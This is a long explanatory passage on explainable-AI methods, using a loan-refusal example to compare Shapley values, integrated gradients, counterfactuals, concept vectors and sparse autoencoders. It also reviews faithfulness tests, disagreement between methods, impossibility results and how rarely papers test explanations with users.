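A network cannot run with the debt ratio missing, so a program that computes Shapley values has to fill it in. It can draw debt ratios from all applicants, which researchers call the interventional (or marginal) approach, or only from applicants with a similar income, which they call the observational (or conditional) approach. The two approaches give the same result when features are independent, as income and debt are in the example so far.

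Now change the case. The lender retrains the network, which no longer reads income at all. It predicts a 50% risk for anyone with high debt and zero for everyone else. Half of applicants have high debt and half have low income, but the two now go together: 80% of people with low income have high debt, compared with 20% of the others. For an applicant with low income and high debt, the calculation gives:

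| | Fill in independently | Fill in by correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with nothing known | 25% | 25% |
| Risk with income known | 25% | 40% |
| Risk with debt known | 50% | 50% |
| Risk with both known | 50% | 50% |
| Credit to income | 0 points | 7.5 points |
| Credit to debt | 25 points | 17.5 points |

Income gets 7.5 points in the last column, although the network never uses it, because it helps predict the debt. *RelShap* (2026) shows that in a linear model where one feature completely determines another, exactly half the credit of the determined feature moves to the one that determines it.

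Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same thing in American health records. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit for the model's predictions when they filled in missing values by correlation.

Filling in independently avoids this but creates impossible applicants. If a program draws an applicant's age and the age of her oldest account separately, some of the results will be 20-year-olds with accounts opened 30 years ago. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that a model must extrapolate to such cases because they lie in regions with little or no training data. Its outputs there still count towards the average. Filling in by correlation is difficult in practice because nobody knows the exact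 distribution of one feature given the others, so the program has to estimate it.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both choices introduce serious problems. Chen and colleagues reply that each suits a different purpose, and they test this in two experiments. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the features to their average values one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the independent ranking. This result was almost inevitable, because in a linear model the independent Shapley value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly the change that the experiment measures.

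In the second, more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Filling in values by correlation recovered more of the 40 genes, because it gave credit to genes that the model had left out.

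Independent filling suits a refused applicant better because she needs to know about the lender's actual network. Someone who suspects that the network uses debt as a stand-in for a trait the lender excluded has a reason to prefer correlated filling. The name SHAP is used for both, so a chart's reader needs to know which one it shows. Lundberg and Lee define their values using correlations between features, but assume the features are independent to speed up estimation. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the correlated version standard.

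Neither kind of Shapley value can show what causes default, though people sometimes interpret them that way. The scorecard's weights couldn't show it either.

### Gradients and heat maps

A photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs even in black and white, which is far too many for averaging over orderings. For images, researchers often use the gradient instead. A saliency map colours each pixel by the derivative of the network's score for a class, such as "fireboat", with respect to that pixel's brightness. One backward pass through the network computes all 10,000 derivatives.

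The derivative shows which pixels would change the score if they changed slightly, but these are not necessarily the pixels that produced the score. In the original loan case, the applicant is well inside the region where the risk is 50%, so a small change to her income or debt doesn't change the risk. Both gradients are zero, even though the two features account for the entire prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes the same failure in a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat.

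Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline, for which they suggest a black image. It adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the input *x*:

IG<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) = (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*′<sub>*i*</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*<sub>*i*</sub> dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the black image brightens into the photograph, so the integral includes the stretch where the score was still rising. In practice, the computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. The results for all pixels add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the black image's score.

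Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, but many inputs may satisfy that, and they can give different explanations. We can treat each threshold in the loan network as a very steep slope, so that gradients exist. One baseline with a predicted risk of zero is a person with an income of $60,000 and no debt. On the way from there to the applicant, the debt ratio passes 35% after 87.5% of the distance, and income drops below $30,000 after about 91%. The risk jumps at the later point, so income gets all 50 points. Another such baseline is a person with an income of $33,000 and no debt. From there, income drops below $30,000 halfway along, and the risk jumps when the debt ratio passes 35%, so debt gets all 50 points.

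Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only path that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves new versions under different conditions. These results concern the path from the baseline to the input and don't settle which baseline to use. With a black baseline, the formula gives zero to every black pixel because *x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*′<sub>*i*</sub> is zero, so the body of a black cat gets no credit for the label "cat".

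A heat map also shows only where the influential pixels are. If it highlights the lower left lung on a chest X-ray, the network may be responding to the shape of a shadow, its density, or a wire that crosses it.

The same applicant has now received credits of 17.5 and 22.5, 50 and 0, 0 and 50, and 0 and 0. Such conflicts are common in real applications. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which explanation is correct, because each method depends on its own choice of reference point or of what a missing feature means. They propose that anyone who publishes an attribution report those choices.

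Practitioners rarely choose an explanation method for its assumptions. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 71% had used feature attribution, and between them they had used 16 different techniques. Just over half had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% because rigorous research supported it.

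### The smallest change that would have mattered

The applicant may care less about how to divide 40 points than about what would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling her just that, in a sentence such as "If your income had been $30,000, you would have been approved." To find such a sentence, they search for an altered case *x*′ that solves

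min<sub>*x*′</sub> max<sub>λ</sub> λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *y*′ is the output the applicant wanted, and *d* measures how far the altered case *x*′ is from the real one. The program solves for *x*′, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to *y*′. This is similar to training a network, except that the parameters stay fixed and the input changes.

The distance needs a common scale for dollars and percentages. Wachter and colleagues suggest

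*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> |*x*<sub>*k*</sub> − *x*′<sub>*k*</sub>| / MAD<sub>*k*</sub>

where MAD<sub>*k*</sub>, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature *k* from its median. This formula tends to change a few features and leave the rest alone, which keeps the sentence short.

The applicant could have got the loan with $3,000 more income or with a debt ratio five points lower. If the median absolute deviation (MAD) is $10,000 for income and 10 points for the debt ratio, the distances are 0.3 and 0.5, and she will be told about income. If incomes vary less among the lender's applicants and their MAD is $5,000, the income change has a distance of 0.6, and she will be told about debt instead, even though neither she nor the network has changed.

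Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance measure matters with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what changes to these inputs would have given each student an average prediction. For the first student, one distance measure lowered the grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and left the exam score nearly unchanged. The MAD formula instead lowered the exam score from 39 to 34 and left the grade average alone. The first, cruder measure also proposed grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4 for other students. Because one case can have many good answers, they recommend giving people several.

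Readers can easily mistake a single counterfactual for a full list of reasons. The sentence about income does not mention debt, but the applicant's debt was just as necessary for the refusal. The problem is more serious in the law school example. The MAD counterfactuals for both Black students included becoming white, which revealed that the network used race. Those for the three white students left race unchanged, so someone who saw only these might have thought race was irrelevant.

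The search also treats features as independent, although a person who earns more may well have a lower debt ratio. Wachter and colleagues defend this assumption for checking records, since a clerk can mistype an income without affecting anything else in the file. The assumption is harder to defend if the applicant takes the sentence as advice, and whether acting on it would get her the loan is a separate question.

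For images, the smallest change that switches a network's answer is usually useless as an explanation, because it may alter many pixels by amounts too small for a person to see. Wachter and colleagues therefore thought their method needed more research before people could rely on it for photographs.

### A direction for an idea

People can understand some of a model's inputs, such as a loan applicant's income, but not individual pixels. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduces TCAV, a method that measures how much a network's output depends on an idea people can name, such as stripes, even if the network never had a label for it. TCAV needs examples of the idea and access to the network's internal activity.

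An analyst collects a set of pictures of striped things (about 30 in some experiments) and a set of random pictures. She runs both sets through the network and records the activity of one layer. If the layer has 1,000 neurons, each picture becomes a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the striped pictures from the random ones. The concept vector *v* is the arrow at right angles to that boundary, pointing to the striped side.

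To measure its influence on the label "zebra", the analyst takes a zebra photograph and calculates what happens to the zebra score when the layer's activity moves slightly along the arrow:

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*

Here *a*(*x*) is the layer's activity for photograph *x*, and *h* turns that activity into the zebra score. A positive *S* means that a little more of the "striped" direction would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs with a positive *S*. A TCAV score of 0.9 means that the effect is positive for nine photographs in ten, but it does not measure the size of the effect, which may be tiny in every one.

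Any two sets of pictures will produce some arrow, even if both are random, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They keep the concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

This check shows that the direction affects the output, but not that the direction means what its name says, though people readily conclude both. Kim and colleagues made a concept vector from pictures labelled "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures. The vector captures whatever distinguishes the examples from the random set, which may be broader or narrower than the concept the analyst intended.

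A lender could use the same method to test whether its network treats seasonal workers differently, even though the application form has no box for seasonal work. The lender would collect the files of known seasonal workers and compare them with random files. But if seasonal workers also tend to have low incomes, the arrow might point towards low income instead. Kim and colleagues' variant for related concepts would help, because it trains the classifier on two chosen sets, in this case seasonal workers and other workers with the same incomes.

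### Concepts that nobody chose

Concept vectors can only test for ideas that someone has already thought of. Examining a network's neurons one at a time is an unreliable way to find the others, because single neurons seldom stand for single ideas. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks represent more ideas than they have neurons by giving each idea a direction that involves many neurons.

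A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find these directions from recorded activity, without any labels. Researchers call the results "features", although they are parts of the internal activity rather than inputs. For a layer's activity **x**, the autoencoder computes

**z** = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub>**x** + **b**<sub>enc</sub>)

**x̂** = *W*<sub>dec</sub>**z** + **b**<sub>dec</sub>

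ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each entry of **z** says how active one feature is. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction belonging to one feature, and **x̂** is an attempt to rebuild the original activity from the active features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual training goal, which is to minimise the average of

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**z**‖<sub>1</sub>

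The reconstruction term, on the left, is the squared error in rebuilding the activity. The sparsity term is λ times the sum of the feature activities, which adds a penalty for every feature the network uses.

A layer with two neurons can show how the penalty works. Suppose their activity is (3, 4). One feature pointing along (0.6, 0.8) can reconstruct this with an activity of 5, while two features that each follow one neuron need activities of 3 and 4. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is 5λ for the single feature and 7λ for the pair, so training favours the single one. As a side effect, the penalty also lowers that feature's activity. If λ is 1, the total is lowest when the activity is 4.5 instead of 5, because the small error adds less to the total than the extra half point of activity would.

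Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied it to an image network, using 8,192 features that together account for 99.8% of the variance in the activity on test pictures. That figure measures how well the features rebuild the activity, not whether a person can understand any of them, and neither term in the training goal measures that either.

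Researchers label features after finding them. If the lender used a language model to read applicants' letters, a researcher would find the passages on which a feature is most active and look for what they have in common. If the top twenty all mentioned illness, she would label the feature "illness". With thousands of features, researchers often have another language model write the descriptions, then test whether it can use a description alone to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that its features scored better on this kind of test than those found by comparable methods.

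A label based on the strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones. The "illness" feature might also be weakly active whenever a letter mentions a hospital, including letters from nurses about their jobs. The label also describes only when the feature is active. An active feature may not affect the decision, though people often assume it does. To find out, the researcher has to intervene by adding or removing activity along the feature's direction while the model processes a letter, then checking whether the predicted risk of default changes. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) mentions this possibility alongside reading the top examples.

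## How is an explanation tested?

Suppose the lender's software prints a short list of reasons beside each score. The lender could test the list by checking whether loan officers make better decisions with it, whether ordinary people can use it to predict the network's output, or whether it does well on a formal measure such as brevity. Doshi-Velez and Kim call these application-grounded, human-grounded and functionally grounded evaluation.

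### With people and without

In an application-grounded test, the intended users do their real job. Loan officers would decide applications with and without the list, and the lender would count the good borrowers they refused and the bad loans they approved. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a program that offers students homework hints, which succeeds if the students do better in a later test. They also want explanations compared with ones that people write, since a list that helps more than no explanation may still help less than a colleague's note. A good result is the strongest evidence that an explanation is useful, but only for the job and the kind of user tested. It also doesn't establish whether the explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the highlighted punctuation marks showed.

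Loan officers' time is expensive, so a human-grounded test gives members of the public a simpler task. They might choose the better of two explanations, which measures only what people find convincing. They might instead see an application with its list of reasons and predict whether the network approved the loan, which is called forward simulation. Or they might say what would have to change for the network to approve it. In the last two tasks, the right answer is what the network does, even when the network is wrong about the borrower, so these tasks measure how well people understand the model. But a reader who sees "two recent late payments" will predict a refusal whether or not late payments affected the network's score.

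A functionally grounded test measures a proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as the number of features it lists or the depth of a decision tree, without involving people. Researchers can apply it to thousands of cases in minutes, but a count of features shows only that a list is short, not whether readers understand it. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend such tests mainly for types of model that user experiments have already validated. The tests may also suit methods too immature for a user study, or cases where experimenting on people would be unethical.

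In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim said it was an open problem which formulas for scoring explanations predict success in which real tasks. They suggested filling in a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells, and acknowledged that every cell would need its own experiment. In 2026, Moshkovitz and colleagues criticised researchers for still often optimising such formulas without checking whether better scores are associated with better decisions.

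### Removing the important features

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the model, so researchers usually test it without human participants. In the simplest test, they remove the features that the explanation ranks highest and run the model again. If the output barely changes, that is evidence against the explanation.

The network refused the applicant because her income was below $30,000 and her debt ratio was above 35%. An explanation that attributed the refusal to the age of her accounts would fail the test, since changing the age leaves her risk at 50%. Replacing her debt ratio of 40% with a typical 25% cuts the risk to zero, and so does replacing her income of $27,000 with a typical $45,000. Both the attribution that gave all 50 points to income and the one that gave all 50 to debt therefore pass.

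With photographs, the tester has to put something in place of the missing pixels. A picture with a grey hole in it differs from anything the network saw in training, and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that the output may change for that reason alone. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tries to solve this problem with a procedure called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

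1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every picture in the dataset.
2. Remove the highest-ranked pixels, say the top 10%, from every picture.
3. Train a new network on the altered pictures and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with larger shares, training five times at each step to average out chance.

The new network was trained on pictures with holes, so unfamiliarity with the holes no longer lowers its accuracy. If its accuracy still falls a lot, the missing pixels held information that the remaining ones could not replace. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* removed the 70% of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest, and the retrained network was still as accurate as the original. This is a poor result for integrated gradients as a way of finding the important pixels.

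It is weaker evidence of whether integrated gradients described the original network. As *GANMEX* (2020) notes, ROAR measures a series of retrained networks, so it mainly shows whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Suppose the lender's network relies on the applicant's postcode, and the file also records the nearest branch. A network retrained without postcodes can use the branch instead and be just as accurate. An explanation that named the postcode would then score badly even though it was correct. The 2018 benchmark paper warns that when several features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until the procedure has removed all of them.

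ROAR also favours blurry maps. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the two best methods produced smooth maps, and the researchers suspected that this smoothness was why those methods led. When they smoothed the maps from their own method, it performed about as well as those two. Smoothing uses no information about the network, so it cannot have made the maps more faithful. Performance probably improved because a network can guess a single missing pixel from its neighbours but not a whole missing patch. The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that this bias is persistent and also affects a related test called ROAD.

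### Maps that ignore the model

A heat map that explains a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. After 17 steps, no learned weights remained. At each step they redrew the heat maps and compared them with the originals.

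When layers of the network were randomized, the plain gradient map changed, as it should. So did the map from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer to mark whole regions of the picture. But guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it computes gradients backward through the network, gave nearly the same map however many layers were random. Anyone using it to look for a fault in the trained network would have seen nearly the same map with or without the fault.

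With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after many blocks had been randomized. But the signs of the credits became meaningless almost as soon as the first block was randomized, and with signs included, the rank correlation with the original map dropped to zero. The outline survives because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, that difference is the pixel's brightness, so the photograph remains visible whatever the gradients are.

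In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it got more than 95% of them right. The network could only have memorised the labels, since they no longer had anything to do with the pictures. For handwritten digits, integrated gradients still produced maps that clearly showed the digit, and an analyst could have mistaken them for explanations of a working network.

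An edge detector is a standard image-processing routine that marks sharp changes in brightness without any trained model, and its output looked strikingly like the maps from some explanation methods. Adebayo and colleagues showed how this can happen in a network with one convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which units around it are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the map will show the outline of a bird even if the network's weights are random. This helps to explain why the maps are so convincing, since people who see the bird outlined conclude that the network recognised it.

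A method that fails these checks is unsuitable for any job that depends on what the network learned, but passing them is much weaker evidence that a method is suitable. A program that coloured the pixels according to an arbitrary scramble of the weights would pass the first check, because its map would change whenever any weight did.

Whether a method fails a test can depend on the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built tasks in which each picture contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed. When a picture contains one object on a plain background, a map that outlines the object may look the same for a good network and a random one because there is nothing else to outline. The 2018 result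 holds for the networks and pictures in that experiment, but it does not show that guided backpropagation always ignores the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that no single test captures every aspect of faithfulness, and that a method may pass some tests and fail others.

### When the methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

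Almost all of the participants thought that they couldn't compare the sizes of the credits that different methods gave to features, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. They worried when two methods named different top features, ranked them differently, or gave them opposite signs. One participant had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

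Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |top<sub>*k*</sub>(*A*) ∩ top<sub>*k*</sub>(*B*)| / *k*

Suppose explanation *A* ranks debt, income and late payments highest, in that order, and *B* ranks debt, late payments and account age highest. They share two of their three top features, so their feature agreement is 0.67. Only debt has the same position in both, so their rank agreement, a stricter measure, is 0.33. Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, for both simple models and neural networks.

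They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose. Sarpong and Commey argue that two methods may answer different questions, so disagreement alone doesn't prove that either explanation is wrong. Two methods that trace edges will agree very well, whether or not their explanations are right. But a data scientist who picks a favourite is not testing the explanations, and may also pick whichever one makes the model look best. The owner of a biased model can also manipulate a post-hoc explanation so that the model looks unbiased.

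### Why an attribution may reveal nothing about the next step

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without further knowledge of the model, using a feature's attribution to predict the effect of changing that feature may be no better than guessing. An applicant who learns that her debt ratio added 20 points to her risk will probably conclude that she should reduce her debt, but the attribution alone may not support that conclusion.

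The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits for one case add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction over some baseline:

Σ<sub>*j*</sub> φ<sub>*j*</sub> = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)]

It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the credit its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. For integrated gradients with a single baseline case, the average is the prediction for that case.

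It is easiest to see why the theorem holds with networks that use only the debt ratio. Completeness then fixes the credit for debt exactly: it is the applicant's risk minus the average risk. Here are three such networks, and an applicant whose debt ratio is 40%:

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at a debt ratio of 38% | 28% | 32% | 28% |
| Risk at 40% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
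| Risk at 42% | 32% | 28% | 32% |
| Average risk over all applicants | 10% | 10% | 45% |
| Credit to debt | +20 points | +20 points | −15 points |

Debt gets the same credit in networks A and B, but a little less debt would help the applicant under A and hurt her under B. Networks A and C make the same predictions for her and everyone near her, but debt's credit has opposite signs in the two because C predicts higher risks for people with very different debts. Changing only the predictions far from the applicant can give debt almost any credit, so someone who sees only the credit can't tell what happens near 40%.

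The general proof uses the same idea and needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood she is asking about. Second, the collection of possible models must include functions that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and consist of straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption. A collection of only linear models doesn't, because a straight line that rises near the applicant rises everywhere.

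Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in the language of medical testing. A user looks at the credit and decides whether the model has one behaviour, such as "risk falls as debt rises", or the opposite one. Specificity is the chance of correctly accepting the first, and sensitivity the chance of correctly detecting the second, each for the least favourable model. For every rule the user might follow,

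specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit.

The theorem is about the least favourable model. Training might never produce a network like B, in which case the credit could be a good guide in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five standard tables and three sets of images, and took 20 test cases from each dataset. They found the true answers by moving one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and running the network on the altered copies. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment, both at predicting which direction would raise the output and at finding features to which the network was sensitive. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

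These results are a serious problem for a common use of Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers took values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. If the average risk under network C were 30%, debt would get a credit of exactly zero, even though the risk would still rise with debt. The credit would still be correct as debt's share of the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average, as the method divides it.

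The alternative is to ask the network directly. The lender can run the application with a debt ratio of 38%, then 36%, and see what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many such runs are enough to detect that a network depends on a feature. If the output can change by at most *L* for each unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect any effect of at least ε within a range δ, then *n* random runs detect it with probability

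1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))<sup>*n*</sup>

With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs detect the effect 92% of the time. Ten features that may act together, such as the ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, need about 20,000 runs for a similar result. For one applicant and a few features, direct testing takes few runs and answers the question she asked. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so direct testing cannot replace a map of a whole photograph.

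*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a separate theorem about models that a company retrains. It starts from the Rashomon effect, the existence of many models that fit the data equally well. Suppose body weight and waist size are nearly interchangeable, so that one training run produces a model that relies on weight and the next produces one that relies on waist size. A faithful ranking of the features has to put weight first for one model and waist size first for the other, so it changes when the model is retrained. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models. The solution is to leave the two features unranked, though people then don't learn which one matters more.

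### Sparse autoencoders against a plain instruction

Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders by checking whether the features they find work better than a simpler tool for some purpose. A common purpose is steering, or changing what a language model writes. A developer who wants a model to refuse dangerous requests can find a feature that seems to represent refusal and increase its activity while the model runs. She can also write "refuse dangerous requests" in the instructions, or train the model a little further on examples of good refusals, without knowing anything about the model's internal activity.

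*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports that instructions and further training often steered models better than interpretability methods did in AxBench, a 2025 benchmark. Citing AxBench and an earlier study, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2026) write that explanations from sparse autoencoders steer models inadequately and do worse than simpler baselines.

A poor result at steering undermines a common argument for feature labels, which is that turning up a feature changes the output in the expected direction. That change shows the feature has some effect, but a developer needs to know whether the effect is larger or more precise than she could get by instructing the model. The poor result doesn't show that the features are imaginary or that their labels are wrong. An instruction can change what a model does without revealing how the model does it, so it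 can't replace features as a way to find out what the model represents.

Sparse autoencoders look more promising for other uses. Orgad and colleagues count some methods that use them to edit models among the work shown to be useful. They set four conditions for work that changes a model's output. The method must beat ordinary alternatives at the task, and intervening on the parts of the model it identifies must have the predicted effect. The finding must also carry over to other settings, such as models of a different size, and the change must leave unrelated abilities intact. They object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve".

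### How often anyone asks people

Most of the tests so far involve no users. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to count how many papers involve them. With a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 whose title or abstract contained "XAI", or a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning".

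A second search narrowed the 18,254 papers to 253 that also had a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people read each of these, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their explanations on people. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers work, reports 126. Either number is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

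The share is rough and probably much too low. The calculation counts the other 18,001 papers as having no user test, but nobody read them. The second search covered only titles and abstracts, and its search terms did not include "study" or "participants", so it could have missed papers that describe user tests in those words. The total also includes papers that only mention explainable AI and had no explanation method to test.

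Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had undercounted by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods on people. But they also cite a 2023 review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five papers included an evaluation with users. These surveys cover different sets of papers, so the share across the field is unknown, but in all of them most papers did not test with users.

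The count also doesn't measure the quality of the tests. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some used two or three experts, and many used college students instead of the pilots or doctors who would use the system. Many measured plausibility, simply asking participants whether they found the method explainable or having them compare it with an obviously bad alternative.

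Moshkovitz and colleagues collected 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, 11% included a user study, and 11% formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve.

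They checked 25 of the answers by hand and disagreed with three, an error rate of 12%. Errors at that rate would matter little for the 77% but could matter a great deal for the 11%, since wrong answers alone might produce a figure of that size, or might leave many real user studies uncounted. The check was too small, and spread over too many questions, to show which. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

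In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% checked explanations against expert knowledge, 38% ran sanity checks and 35% used a numerical measure. Only 12% ran a user study, and 24% either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. The most common check, comparison with expert knowledge, is doubtful because agreement with an expert shows only that an explanation is plausible. If the network has learned something wrong, a faithful explanation should conflict with what the expert expects.

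Even so, about three quarters of the 34 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied users may have been more likely to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

### Better foundations or more useful results

Moshkovitz and colleagues think the field has worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before deciding what an explanation should do. They want researchers to put more effort into definitions and tests while still developing methods. Researchers should state exactly what their explanation is for and who will use it, make a claim that an experiment could refute, and test that claim with the intended users. Under these rules, the lender could claim that officers who see its list of reasons will catch more data-entry errors, then test whether they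 do, but it could not claim that the list "increases transparency".

Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss several objections to developing a theory of explanation first. Many current methods may be so flawed that building a theory around them would waste time, and quick experiments may help practitioners sooner. The strongest objection is that deep learning succeeded before anyone had a good theory of it. They answer that anyone could see deep learning's predictions getting more accurate, whereas explanation research has no such clear signal of progress. This convincingly explains why trial and error has worked badly in explanation research, but it may equally be an argument for finding a good practical measure first and leaving the definitions until later.

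Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by the actions it enables, meaning decisions that people would not otherwise have taken and that serve some goal outside interpretability. They rate work on how precisely it specifies the action and how well it shows that the action helps. A paper that identifies mislabelled training examples, removes them and measures the gain in accuracy scores high, while a paper with only the claim that its findings "could inform safety research" scores low on both criteria.

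David Bau, whom Orgad and colleagues cite, defends curiosity-driven research by arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this, and want to keep track of usefulness without demanding it from every paper immediately. Others think that only uses that improve safety should count, since insights that make models more capable may also make them more dangerous. Orgad and colleagues prefer to count improvements in both safety and capability. They also concede that for many lines of research there is no decisive evidence yet that interpretability works better than the alternatives.

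The two proposals overlap a good deal, since both begin by naming a user and a task, and each covers a weakness in the other. Exact definitions are not enough. Lundberg and Lee specified precisely which conditions Shapley values satisfy, but an applicant still can't learn from them whether to reduce her debt. Usefulness is not enough either, because an unfaithful explanation can improve decisions for a while. Orgad and colleagues require faithfulness when someone claims to have found the part of a model that causes a behaviour. But for explanations shown to users, their most direct measure is whether people perform better, and the highlighted punctuation marks would pass that test until the model started making new kinds of mistakes.

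## Do explanations help people decide better?

Suppose the lender's network recommends approving or refusing each application, and a loan officer makes the final decision. With only two possible decisions, an officer who rejects a wrong recommendation ends up with the right answer, so her accuracy is

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*)

where *p* is the share of the advice that is right, *a* is the share of right advice she accepts, and *w* is the share of wrong advice she accepts. If the network is right 80% of the time and she accepts 75% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice, she scores 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 40% = 68%.

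The lender now adds an explanation to each recommendation, which could change her behaviour in either of these ways:

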